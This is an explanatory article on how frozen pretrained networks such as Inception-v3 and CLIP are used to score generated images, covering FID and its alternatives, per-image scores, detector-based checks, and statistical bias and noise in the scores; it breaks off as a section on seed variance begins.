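# How reliable fixed pretrained feature extractors are as automated graders of generated images

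## What it means for a fixed network to grade generated images

An automated grader of generated images is a program that scores the images made by another program, the generator. Most graders use a neural network trained earlier for a different job, such as sorting photographs into categories. This network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a simple rule turns the features into a score. The network is fixed, or frozen, if nobody updates it during grading, even as the generators change.

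*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known score of this kind, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID has been the standard measure in academic work on image generation for nearly a decade (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*). It uses a network from 2015 that was built to recognise objects, not to judge generated images.

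### Why people stopped rating every image

The obvious way to find out whether generated pictures look real is to ask people. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to tell generated pictures from real ones. The human error rate is the share of pictures that people misjudge. With an even mix of real and generated pictures, an error rate of 50% means that people do no better than guessing.

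The workers' answers depended on the set-up and on how motivated the workers were. They also changed drastically once the researchers told workers about their mistakes, because the workers then got better at spotting flaws. So Salimans and his co-authors proposed running a ready-made image classifier over some 50,000 generated pictures instead and computing a score from its outputs. In their tests, this score correlated well with human judgement.

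Cost was another reason to automate grading. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to make human testing cheap and standard. In their cheaper version, thirty people each judge 100 pictures in about ten minutes, which costs $60 per generator. A more elaborate version, which flashes each picture for a fraction of a second, takes an hour per person, or $360 in total at the same wage.

Sixty dollars buys only 3,000 human judgements. Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated pictures, and having a person judge each of those once, at the same rate, would cost about $1,000 and take 83 hours. One judgement per picture is also few, since at least five people rated every image in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023). The $1,000 would also cover only one version of one generator, while a team training a generator wants to evaluate every version it saves. According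 to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the decision when to stop training usually depends on picture quality, and human rating is too slow for it.

For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) paid more than 1,000 people for 207,000 responses on 41 generators. Few groups could do that for each new model, and smaller studies are often hard to repeat. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 papers for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* and found that many relied on automatic measures alone or described their human studies too poorly for anyone to reproduce them. A frozen network, by contrast, returns the same score when it is given the same files and run with the same software.

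### The generators

A generator starts from random noise and often an instruction, either a class label such as "lemon" or a text prompt. Much of the early evidence on graders comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair the generator with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

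Diffusion models start with pure noise and remove it over many steps, which produces good pictures but takes a lot of computation. One multi-step model that Yang and colleagues tested takes 50 steps and 200 passes through its network for every picture. A one-step generator uses a single pass. Developers design some generators to work in one step and convert others from multi-step models.

### The feature extractors

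Grading generated images takes a second network because comparing them with real images pixel by pixel doesn't work well. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, yet the distance between the two sets of pixel values may be large. The second network's features are useful because they discard such differences, though its training goal determines what else they discard.

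Inception-v3, the extractor used in FID, was trained to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes the network's design, which reduces an image to 2,048 numbers and then converts them into class probabilities in a final layer. FID drops the final layer and keeps the 2,048 numbers.

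CLIP learned from captions instead of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training two networks together, one for pictures and one for text, on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. From a batch of *N* pairs, training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* wrong combinations. The batch size was 32,768, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others. Because pictures and text end up in the same feature space, CLIP can measure how well a picture fits a prompt, which Inception-v3 cannot do. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2 are also trained to match pictures to captions, but with a different training formula.

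Two other common extractors, DINOv2 and MAE (masked autoencoder), are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from pictures without category labels or captions. Roughly, DINOv2 trains one copy of the network to reproduce the features that a second, slowly changing copy computes from a different crop of the same picture. MAE trains the network to fill in hidden patches of a picture.

These goals affect which parts of a picture each extractor weighs most. Stein and colleagues mapped the regions that most affect the comparison of real and generated images. CLIP gave most weight to a few main objects, presumably because captions seldom describe texture or fine detail. MAE spread its weight widely over textures and shapes. DINOv2 was in between, weighting the overall structure as well as the important objects. Inception-v3 concentrated on whatever object it had predicted as the top class, even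 where that object was irrelevant. Heat maps are rather subjective evidence, but the group's quantitative tests agreed with them for the masked models and for CLIP.

### How a sixth finger can disappear

After an earthquake in Tibet, an AI-generated image of a boy trapped under rubble circulated widely online. The boy appeared to have six fingers, which was a key piece of evidence that the image was fake. *HandEval* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) opens with this case and sorts the common faults of generated hands into six kinds, including missing fingers, extra fingers, fused fingers and anatomically impossible bends.

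Near its end, Inception-v3 represents a picture as an 8 × 8 grid with 2,048 numbers for each cell. It then averages each of these numbers over the 64 cells, leaving 2,048 for the whole picture. A hand that fills a single cell contributes roughly a sixty-fourth of that average, or somewhat more in practice, since neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the picture. The averaging also removes any explicit record of where things were.

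Training did not push the network to preserve the missing information either. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so a portrait tends to land in a class such as "bow tie" or "seat belt". A warped hand doesn't change which of these classes is correct, so the network loses no accuracy on its training task if it gives five fingers and six fingers nearly the same features.

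A related result also suggests that a classifier may not need correct shapes. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) reports a test of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, on pictures scrambled to keep local texture but destroy overall shape. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such pictures much harder to recognise. The result applies to Inception-v3 only by analogy, because the test used a different network. Still, a network that can identify an object from its scrambled parts needs little information about how those parts connect, such as how fingers join a palm.

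The 2,048 features hold more than the class label, so a bad hand, such as one with a sixth finger, may well shift some of them even if the predicted class stays the same. Only a test can show whether the shift is large enough to affect a score. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generated pictures of people with visible defects got a better FID than pictures without any. The two groups probably also differed in other ways, such as how often hands were in view, so this is evidence that FID is insensitive to defects, but hardly evidence that defects improve the score.

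The same tolerance is useful in the network's original job, because a good classifier should give one answer for a dog whether it sits or runs. It creates a blind spot, a change that people notice but the grader does not penalise, only when someone uses the network for a task where the discarded detail matters.

### Scores for sets and scores for single pictures

A distribution score is one number that measures how the features of a large set of generated pictures differ, as a group, from those of real pictures. FID compares the averages and covariances of the two sets of features. Such a score can't be calculated for a single picture, so when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wanted to know which parts of one image affect FID, they had to add that image to 49,999 others and work out how the FID of the whole set responded.

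Scoring a whole set of pictures is useful because a generator can fail in ways that aren't visible in any one of them. Naeem and colleagues separate fidelity, how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, from diversity, how much of the variety of real pictures they cover. A generator that produced the same flawless Samoyed every time would have excellent fidelity but too little diversity to be a useful model of dogs. FID combines both properties into one number, so a developer can't tell from a bad FID which of them is at fault.

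A per-image score rates one picture, usually together with its prompt. CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and its features for the prompt. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS are preference models, trained on people's choices between pictures. These scores can be used to pick the best of several candidates or discard failures, which FID cannot do. Averaging a per-image score over 50,000 pictures gives a score for the generator, but that average doesn't penalize repetition, so 50,000 copies of one high-scoring picture would do very well. Per-image scores can also be unreliable on details. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between PickScore's ratings of hands and those of human experts.

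The two kinds of score also differ in how they can be checked against human judgment. A person can tell whether a picture looks real, but not whether a set of 50,000 pictures has the right mix of poses and backgrounds. Stein and colleagues therefore asked their participants only about realism. Comparing a distribution score with such answers doesn't test how well the score measures diversity, which requires other tests.

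### The case for keeping the grader fixed

Continually retraining an old network to fix its known gaps would make its scores hard to compare, as GANs show. A GAN's discriminator keeps changing during training, so its scores depend on which generator it has been training against and for how long, and scores from two training runs are not comparable. Salimans and colleagues began looking for an outside measure because GANs have no objective function for comparing one model with another.

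A frozen extractor gives researchers a common standard for comparing scores. The 2016 paper by Salimans and colleagues links to an Inception file dated December 2015, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the same file six years later. Anyone can download it and check a published score. Researchers need to compute the statistics for the real pictures only once. Yang and colleagues argue that FID can rank pictures wrongly and propose a broader measure, but they still report FID "to facilitate comparison with prior work".

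A fixed extractor's flaws are also easier to account for because they don't change. What researchers learned in 2022 about the features behind FID applies to scores from 2017 too, so a reader can discount the old results accordingly. If the field changed its extractor every year, comparing generators over time would require rescoring the old ones, which is possible only if their weights or images still exist. Human raters don't provide this continuity. The people who rated images in 2016 are no longer the ones doing the rating, and if feedback on their mistakes made workers harsher within one experiment, years of exposure to generated images have presumably had a similar effect on everyone.

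The benefit of a fixed extractor is limited because other parts of the grading procedure can still change. For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 new images from each generator and scored them all with one pipeline, and they warn that their results may differ slightly from those in the original papers.

### Four questions about reliability

A grader's reliability depends on the answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

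Whether a score agrees with people depends on which people are asked and what they are asked, since an image can look real and still ignore the prompt. Early reports on Inception-based scores were favourable, but Stein and colleagues later found that no existing metric correlated strongly with human judgements of realism.

FID varies slightly between samples of 50,000 pictures from the same generator, so a lead smaller than that variation doesn't show that one generator is better. Even a precise score may not agree with human judgment. Scoring pictures by file size, for example, would be perfectly repeatable but useless as a measure of quality.

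A fixed extractor's scores can become less valid as generators change, a problem called grader drift. An extractor that separated the blurry GAN pictures of 2017 from better ones may fail to separate good pictures from excellent ones. One warning sign is that several recent generators have better FIDs than real photographs do, although Yang and colleagues observe that the generated pictures can still be distinguished from real ones.

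A score's reliability on ordinary pictures is little evidence of its reliability on pictures found by searching for good scores. The search can be as simple as generating many candidates and keeping the one that scores best, or it can mean training the generator on the score. Training directly on FID long seemed impractical, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of pictures and a training step handles perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues found a way round this in April 2026. By October, *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) was using their method to fine-tune generators on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together. Such training can lead to what *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking", in which the score improves much more slowly under held-out extractors than under those used in training.

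Drift and optimisation are hard to distinguish in practice. Yang and colleagues describe the past decade of research as a collective, indirect "gradient descent" on FID, with each group keeping the changes that lowered the score. On that view, the field was selecting generators that suited Inception-v3 long before anyone trained on its features directly, and some of what looks like drift may be slow optimisation.

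## Computing a score from a fixed feature extractor

FID reduces two folders of image files to a single number. That number depends on which real images go into the comparison and how a program resizes and stores the files, as well as on the formula, so two FIDs are comparable only if these choices match.

### From image files to features

The calculation starts with a set of real images, called the reference set. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training set and compared them with 50,000 generated ones. Yang and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, generating 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Generators that follow text prompts have no such obvious reference set. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues describe 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions, as a common choice. FID measures only the distance from the reference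 set, so a generator of excellent watercolours would presumably score badly against COCO.

Next, the program resizes every picture to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size Inception-v3 was built for. Shrinking a picture properly requires blurring it first, with more blur for larger reductions. Otherwise fine detail turns into false patterns, called aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID used a filter of the same width for every reduction. When they shrank portraits from 1,024 pixels to 299, hair and glasses came out noisy. The two versions also resized the same portrait differently, so it produced different Inception features.

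File format also affects the score. A team that stores its training images as JPEGs can improve its FID by compressing its generated images too, even though compression only removes information. Parmar and colleagues released a standard version, Clean-FID, which adjusts the resizing filter to how much each image is shrunk. They point out that resizing and compression affect any score computed from the processed files, so switching to another extractor does not fix the problem.

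Inception-v3 then converts each picture into 2,048 features, taken from its last pooling layer. For each set, the program calculates the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers. The diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. Because the table is symmetric, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the need to estimate them all is the main reason FID requires so many pictures.

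### The Fréchet distance

Imagine the features of each set as a cloud of points. The Fréchet distance, also known as the 2-Wasserstein distance, measures how far the points of one cloud have to move to form the other. It pairs the points in the cheapest possible way, and its square is the average squared distance between partners. This is hard to calculate for clouds of arbitrary shape in 2,048 dimensions. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds there is an exact formula that needs only the means m₁ and m₂ and the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂:

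FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root.

Suppose an extractor had only two features, and they were uncorrelated. In the real images their means are (0, 0) and their variances are (1, 4). In the generated images the means are (1, 0) and the variances are (1, 1). The means differ only in the first feature, by 1, so the mean term is 1² = 1. Without correlations, the trace term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations, (1 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 1. The two terms add up to 2. This is the squared distance, but researchers report it as the distance.

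This generator has the wrong mean in the first feature and too little variance in the second, but a generator with the right variances and a mean of (√2, 0) would also score 2.

The formula also penalizes differences in how features correlate. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.96 in the generated ones. The formula gives 0.8, even though each feature matches perfectly on its own. If one feature responded to dogs and the other to snow, the formula would penalize a generator that put nearly every dog in snow, even if it produced the right number of dogs and of snowy scenes.

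### The Gaussian assumption

Heusel and colleagues chose means and covariances for practical reasons. In their derivation, two distributions are equal if the averages of enough different functions agree, such as the features themselves, their squares and products, their cubes, and so on. They used only the first two orders, which give the means and covariances. They then treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

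Real features are not Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) note in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% are typically exactly zero. Jayasumana and colleagues add that Inception's final layer can sort the features into 1,000 classes, so one would expect many clusters rather than one. They ran three statistical tests on features of COCO photographs, and all three rejected the Gaussian assumption with p-values of practically zero. The assumption was also rejected for CLIP features. With 30,000 images, such tests reject the assumption even when departures from it are slight, so the p-values are weak evidence about how much damage it does.

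When the assumption fails, the formula still gives a lower bound on the true squared distance, whatever the shape of the clouds. Apart from sampling error, a high FID therefore means that the two sets of features differ, but a low FID means only that their means and covariances are close.

### Perfect scores for faulty pictures

A generator can have an FID of zero and still make an error, such as drawing a sixth finger on every hand, if the error does not affect the extracted features. The means and covariances of the features would then match those of real images, as would every other statistic of the features, so no other formula computed from them could detect the error.

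Real extractors are rarely this insensitive, but some come close for certain defects. In *MSW*, Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) added a red-green checkerboard to COCO photographs, raising red and lowering green in one pixel and doing the reverse in the next. The shift was 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The layers that enlarge the image inside a generator often produce such checkerboards. FID could not reliably distinguish the altered photographs from clean ones at any set size they tested. Their own score, MSW, which applies fixed filters directly to the pixels and uses no trained network, needed eight images to do so.

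The group attributes the failure mainly to the features, which hardly change when the pattern is present. Resizing also contributed. In a related test on ImageNet pictures, it removed more than half of the pattern's amplitude before the image reached the network. People often notice such patterns only at close range, so this is evidence that FID misses a fine-grained texture fault, not that it misses obvious ones.

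Even if the extractor encodes everything, the score can also be wrongly zero when the generated features have the right mean and covariance but the wrong distribution shape. For example, a single feature might follow a standard normal distribution in the real images but always be either +1 or −1, with equal probability, in the generated ones. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet formula gives exactly 0, although the true squared distance between them is about 0.40. Such a generator would produce only two variants of something that varies continuously in real images.

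*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for such impostors, and the ±1 example is its one-dimensional case. For the real images of the two-feature example, with variances 1 and 4, the recipe gives four points: (±√5, 0) with probability 0.1 each and (0, ±√5) with probability 0.4 each. Their variances are 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 and 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4, as required. With 2,048 features, the recipe needs at most 4,096 points.

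The group also tried to build this set from actual images. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and adjusted the pixels of each copy until its features approached one of the target points. The changes were not visible, so the set still had practically no variety, yet its FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value. The final score was not necessarily good, because a set of identical images starts with a very poor FID.

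### Comparing pairs with a kernel

The best-known alternatives to the Fréchet formula compare images in pairs. They use a kernel, a function k(x, y) that rates how similar two lists of features are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

If the real and generated pictures come from the same distribution, a real and a generated picture are on average as similar as two pictures from the same set, and the terms cancel. If the generated pictures lie elsewhere in feature space, or cluster in one part of it, the average similarity between real and generated pictures is too small to cancel the other terms.

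Bińkowski and colleagues built the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) on this idea. KID keeps the Inception features and uses the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³, where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features, 2,048. In their experiments, they averaged the score over 100 draws of 1,000 pictures from each set. The score's first two averages leave out pairs of a picture with itself, which keeps the estimate right on average even for small sets. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) points out that KID can therefore be slightly negative when the sets hardly differ.

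KID needs no Gaussian assumption, but its cubic kernel contains only terms up to the third power, so it compares only means, covariances and skewness (lopsidedness). The ±1 feature and the standard normal have the same mean and variance, and both have zero skewness because they are symmetric, so the KID between them is zero. They first differ in the fourth moment (the average fourth power), which is 1 for the ±1 feature and 3 for the normal. A fourth-degree kernel would detect this difference, but *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) notes that such a kernel cannot separate distributions that differ only beyond the fourth moment.

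CMMD, proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues, removes this limit with a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Despite its name, the kernel does not assume that the features are Gaussian. CMMD also replaces Inception-v3 with the largest public CLIP model, sets σ to 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000 for readability. In a demonstration with two artificial features, the researchers compared a Gaussian cloud with a mixture of four smaller clouds. As they moved the four clouds apart while holding the overall mean and covariance constant, the Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0 and the MMD rose from 0 to 244.9.

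The guarantee concerns only exact zeros, so a score can still be positive but too small to notice. For the ±1 feature against the standard normal, the squared MMD is 0.044 if σ is 1 but only about 0.000000007 if σ is 10, because a kernel much wider than the data gives all pairs nearly the same similarity. These numbers don't carry over to CLIP features, which have many dimensions and a different spread. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the choice of σ had little effect on overall trends, but anyone who applies the same kernel to a different extractor should still check that σ suits the typical distance between its features.

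A kernel can't recover information that the extractor discarded. In the checkerboard test, CMMD detected the pattern that FID missed, but it needed 256 images, while the pixel-based score needed eight. CMMD differs from FID in both the extractor and the distance rule, so the test can't show which change helped.

### Sorting projections

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which Berthet and colleagues published in May 2026, handles the shape of the feature distributions differently, by comparing them along random directions in feature space. For each direction, it projects every picture onto that direction to get a single number. It then sorts the real and generated numbers separately, pairs them by rank, and averages the squared differences. In one dimension this gives the exact Wasserstein distance. MIND averages the result over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies it by three times the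 number of feature dimensions, about 6,000 for Inception, to bring it near the usual range of FID.

For the ±1 feature, sorting gives the true value of 0.40 before scaling. MIND was also harder to manipulate in the experiment with 4,096 copies, where it kept 31.1% of its starting value, compared with 11.2% for FID and 12.2% for an MMD with a Gaussian kernel. MIND works with about 5,000 images.

Haouchat and colleagues explain that each random direction mixes all the coordinates, which dilutes a difference confined to a few of them. MIND also uses Inception features by default, so it misses the same differences as FID when the extractor is the cause. Its advantage is that it compares whatever the features contain more efficiently and more completely.

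### The FD ratio and its average over six extractors

The Fréchet formula works with any extractor, but the resulting numbers are on unrelated scales. Yang and colleagues therefore divide by the distance that real images obtain. The FD ratio (FDr) under a given extractor is

FDr = FD(generated images, training images) / FD(real validation images, training images)

The validation images are 50,000 ImageNet photographs from outside the training set. FDr6 is the plain average of this ratio over six extractors. The table shows the calculation for a small version of pixel-MeanFlow (pMF), a one-step generator.

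| Extractor | Features | Trained on | FD, validation images | FD, pMF | FDr, pMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | ImageNet labels | 1.68 | 3.31 | 1.98 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1,024 | hidden patches, then ImageNet labels | 56.87 | 109.54 | 1.93 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | pictures alone | 14.19 | 143.69 | 10.13 |
| MAE | 1,024 | hidden patches | 0.04 | 0.59 | 13.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 1,152 | captions | 0.60 | 18.77 | 31.03 |
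| CLIP | 1,024 | captions | 5.60 | 130.61 | 23.30 |

The ratios in the last column average 13.70, which is the generator's FDr6. Some ratios differ slightly from the quotient of the rounded distances. ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP would account for almost all of an average of the raw distances, while MAE would contribute almost nothing.

The distance between real validation images and the training set is a sensible unit because even a perfect generator would not score 0. Its images would be like new photographs of the same kind, which do not match the training set exactly, and the real validation images have an FID of 1.68. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the generated images are as close to the training set as other real images are. An FID of 3.31 is hard to interpret by itself, but ratios of 1.98 under Inception-v3 and 31.03 under SigLIP2 show that the extractors give very different estimates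 of how much improvement is left.

A program that replayed the whole training set would score 0, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that the pictures are better than real ones. The score is a ratio of squared distances in feature space, and nobody has shown that this scale matches perception. A ratio of 2 therefore does not mean that the pictures look twice as far from real, although Yang and colleagues describe it as "perceptually twice as far".

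The average also gives the extractors unequal influence. In the table, SigLIP2 and CLIP, both trained on captions, account for about two-thirds of the total, and Inception-v3 for 2%. Halving this generator's FID would lower its FDr6 only from 13.70 to about 13.5. The six extractors are also not fully independent. Yang and colleagues list ConvNeXt-v2 as self-supervised, but the file name of their version indicates later training on ImageNet labels, which may partly explain why its ratio is so close to Inception's. They acknowledge that FDr6 depends on the choice of extractors and keeps the Gaussian assumption, so all six networks could give a low ratio to features whose distribution has the wrong shape.

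### CLIPScore

None of the scores so far checks whether a picture fits its prompt, as CLIPScore does. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where v is the feature vector of the picture and c that of the text. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice the group saw values from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1.

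They designed the score for grading captions of existing photographs, and they recommend putting "A photo depicts" before each caption. Researchers who grade generators instead use it to test a picture against a given text. These researchers often use a different scale as well. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the score as 100 times the cosine, so a cosine of 0.3 scores 30 rather than the 0.75 it would get on the original scale. The score also depends on the version of CLIP, since each version has its own feature space.

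In one of the original tests of CLIPScore, Hessel and colleagues took 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption a higher score in 87.2% of cases. This is good evidence that it can recognise the main objects in photographs, but the test did not cover the number of objects or their arrangement.

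Lu and colleagues give two reasons to expect problems with finer details. CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, which makes it less sensitive to small regions. Its training also treats descriptions as competing matches for each picture, although several can be true at once. The formula also doesn't measure realism, so a crude drawing of a red bicycle may match the prompt "a red bicycle" as well as a photograph does.

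### Preference models

To collect the choices that train a preference model, developers show people two or more pictures generated from the same prompt and ask which one they like best. The model assigns each picture a score s, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred picture scores higher. For one choice between two pictures, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

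The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people choose the first picture. If the preferred picture scores 1 point higher, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, its probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. After training, developers freeze the network and use it like any other fixed grader.

ImageReward adds a small scoring layer to BLIP, a network that processes the picture and the prompt together. Its annotators ranked several pictures for each prompt, and its developers split every ranking into pairs. PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on choices users of a public web application made between two pictures. Where users declared a tie, the training target is 50% for each picture. The score is still a scaled similarity between picture and prompt, so PickScore is in effect CLIPScore with retrained weights. The first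 two versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS) also retrain CLIP, the second on a much larger set of choices. HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model.

The loss contains only differences between the scores of pictures for the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every picture's score for one prompt would not change it. Training therefore does little to show whether a score of 2 for a portrait is better or worse than a score of 2 for a landscape. Comparing two generators on the same prompts avoids this problem because the offsets cancel, but the problem remains when comparing averages from different prompt lists or discarding every picture below one fixed threshold.

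A person's choice also combines realism, fit to the prompt and taste, but the model learns only from the final choice, so a low score does not indicate which of the three was lacking.

### Checking pictures with an object detector

GenEval checks specific facts about a generated image. Its prompts follow simple templates that ask, for instance, for a certain number of clocks or for a dog to the right of a chair. The program runs the image through an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, and then uses fixed rules to compare the boxes with the prompt. To check a number, it counts the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of two boxes. To check a colour, it cuts out the object and has CLIP choose from a list of colour names.

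A picture passes only if it meets every condition in its prompt. GenEval reports the share of passes for six kinds of task: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and matching different colours to different objects. A developer can see that a generator gets colours right but not the number of objects, which an average similarity score would not show.

The detector is a frozen network, and the rules use only its boxes and labels. A bicycle with a melted wheel passes if the detector still labels it a bicycle, and a person with six fingers counts as one person. The rules also score each picture separately, so a generator that put every dog in the same corner could pass each test. Lu and colleagues distinguish checking whether a layout fits the prompt, as GenEval does, from measuring where a generator tends to place things across many pictures.

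## Telling a real difference in score from noise

Suppose one generator has an FID of 1.50 and another has 1.46. The second may be better, or the gap may come from the number of images, the software, the random noise each generator started from, or luck in training. Some of these causes shift every score the same way, while others scatter scores at random.

### Why small samples raise FID

FID compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, and a limited number of images gives only estimates of them. Even a perfect generator, with a true FID of 0, would produce a sample whose mean differs slightly from that of the real images. The formula squares this difference, so an error in either direction increases the distance. Errors in the covariances also increase it, and they matter more because there are far more covariances than means.

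Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian features this bias can be as large as a constant times *d*²/*n*, where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of pictures. They also measured the error on seven ImageNet generators. Nobody knows a generator's exact FID, so they used a corrected estimate from 300,000 pictures as the true value. The table gives the average error of ordinary FID and of three corrected versions.

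| Pictures | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

An error of 0.63 is large by current standards. One of the seven generators has a corrected FID of 0.33, so about two-thirds of its uncorrected score at 50,000 images would be bias.

The bias mostly cancels when two generators are scored on the same number of pictures, because at 50,000 pictures the error differed by only a few hundredths among the seven generators. It does not cancel when the numbers differ, and the same generator would score about 3 points worse on 10,000 pictures than on 50,000. Even at equal sample sizes, Bińkowski and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the worse of two distributions usually gets the better FID. They also proved that no estimator of FID can be unbiased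 in every case.

The FD ratio, which divides a generator's score by the score of real images, does not remove all of the bias. In the earlier example, the generator's FID was 3.31 and the validation images' FID was 1.68, a ratio of about 2.0. If both scores include a bias of 0.63, subtracting it gives a ratio of 2.68/1.05, or about 2.6. The bias therefore makes this generator look closer to real photographs than it is.

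A common correction for the bias from a limited sample comes from *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019). The paper found that FID is almost linear in 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of pictures. It therefore fitted a line to scores from different sample sizes and extended it to 1/*n* = 0 to get FID∞, an estimate of the FID for infinitely many pictures. For example, if the true FID is 2 and the bias is 30,000/*n*, then 20,000 pictures give 3.5 and 40,000 give 2.75. Extending the line through these two scores to 1/*n* = 0 gives 2 × 2.75 − 3.5 = 2, the true FID.

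VALE₂ fits a curve instead of a line, and with 10,000 pictures it was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD, which estimates the bias terms directly, did best with 50,000 pictures but failed completely with 10,000. Extrapolation also works poorly when there are far fewer pictures than features. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports that extrapolating from 150 pictures closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score.

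### Software and class labels

The filter used to resize images can change both the size of the scores and which generator scores best. Parmar and colleagues scored successive checkpoints (saved versions) of a network that turns horses into zebras, and several versions of a face generator. In such comparisons, switching between a filter that causes aliasing and one that prevents it could change which version scored best.

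The way class labels are chosen also affects the score. Some researchers draw 50,000 labels at random, which gives each ImageNet class about 50 pictures, give or take 7. Others generate exactly 50 per class. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that the second method lowers FID by up to 10%, although a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features barely changes. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) found an improvement for every generator tested, probably because equal numbers are closer to the mix of classes in the training set. The match isn't exact, since ImageNet classes contain between 732 and 1,300 pictures.

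*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) puts the advantage at about 0.1 FID and adds that many papers do not describe their method in detail. That difference hardly matters at an FID of 30, but it is more than twice the gap between 1.50 and 1.46. Repeating the measurement would not reveal it, because the same choice shifts the score in the same direction every time. The only remedy is to score both generators with the same procedure.

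### How much luck moves FID

A seed is a number from which a program derives its random choices. The sampling seed determines the noise that a trained generator turns into pictures. The training seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training pictures and any noise added during training. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) measured the effect of both seeds on several hundred networks, using about 100,000 hours of GPU time. All the networks were Scalable Interpolant Transformers (SiT), multi-step generators closely related to diffusion models, and all were trained on ImageNet.

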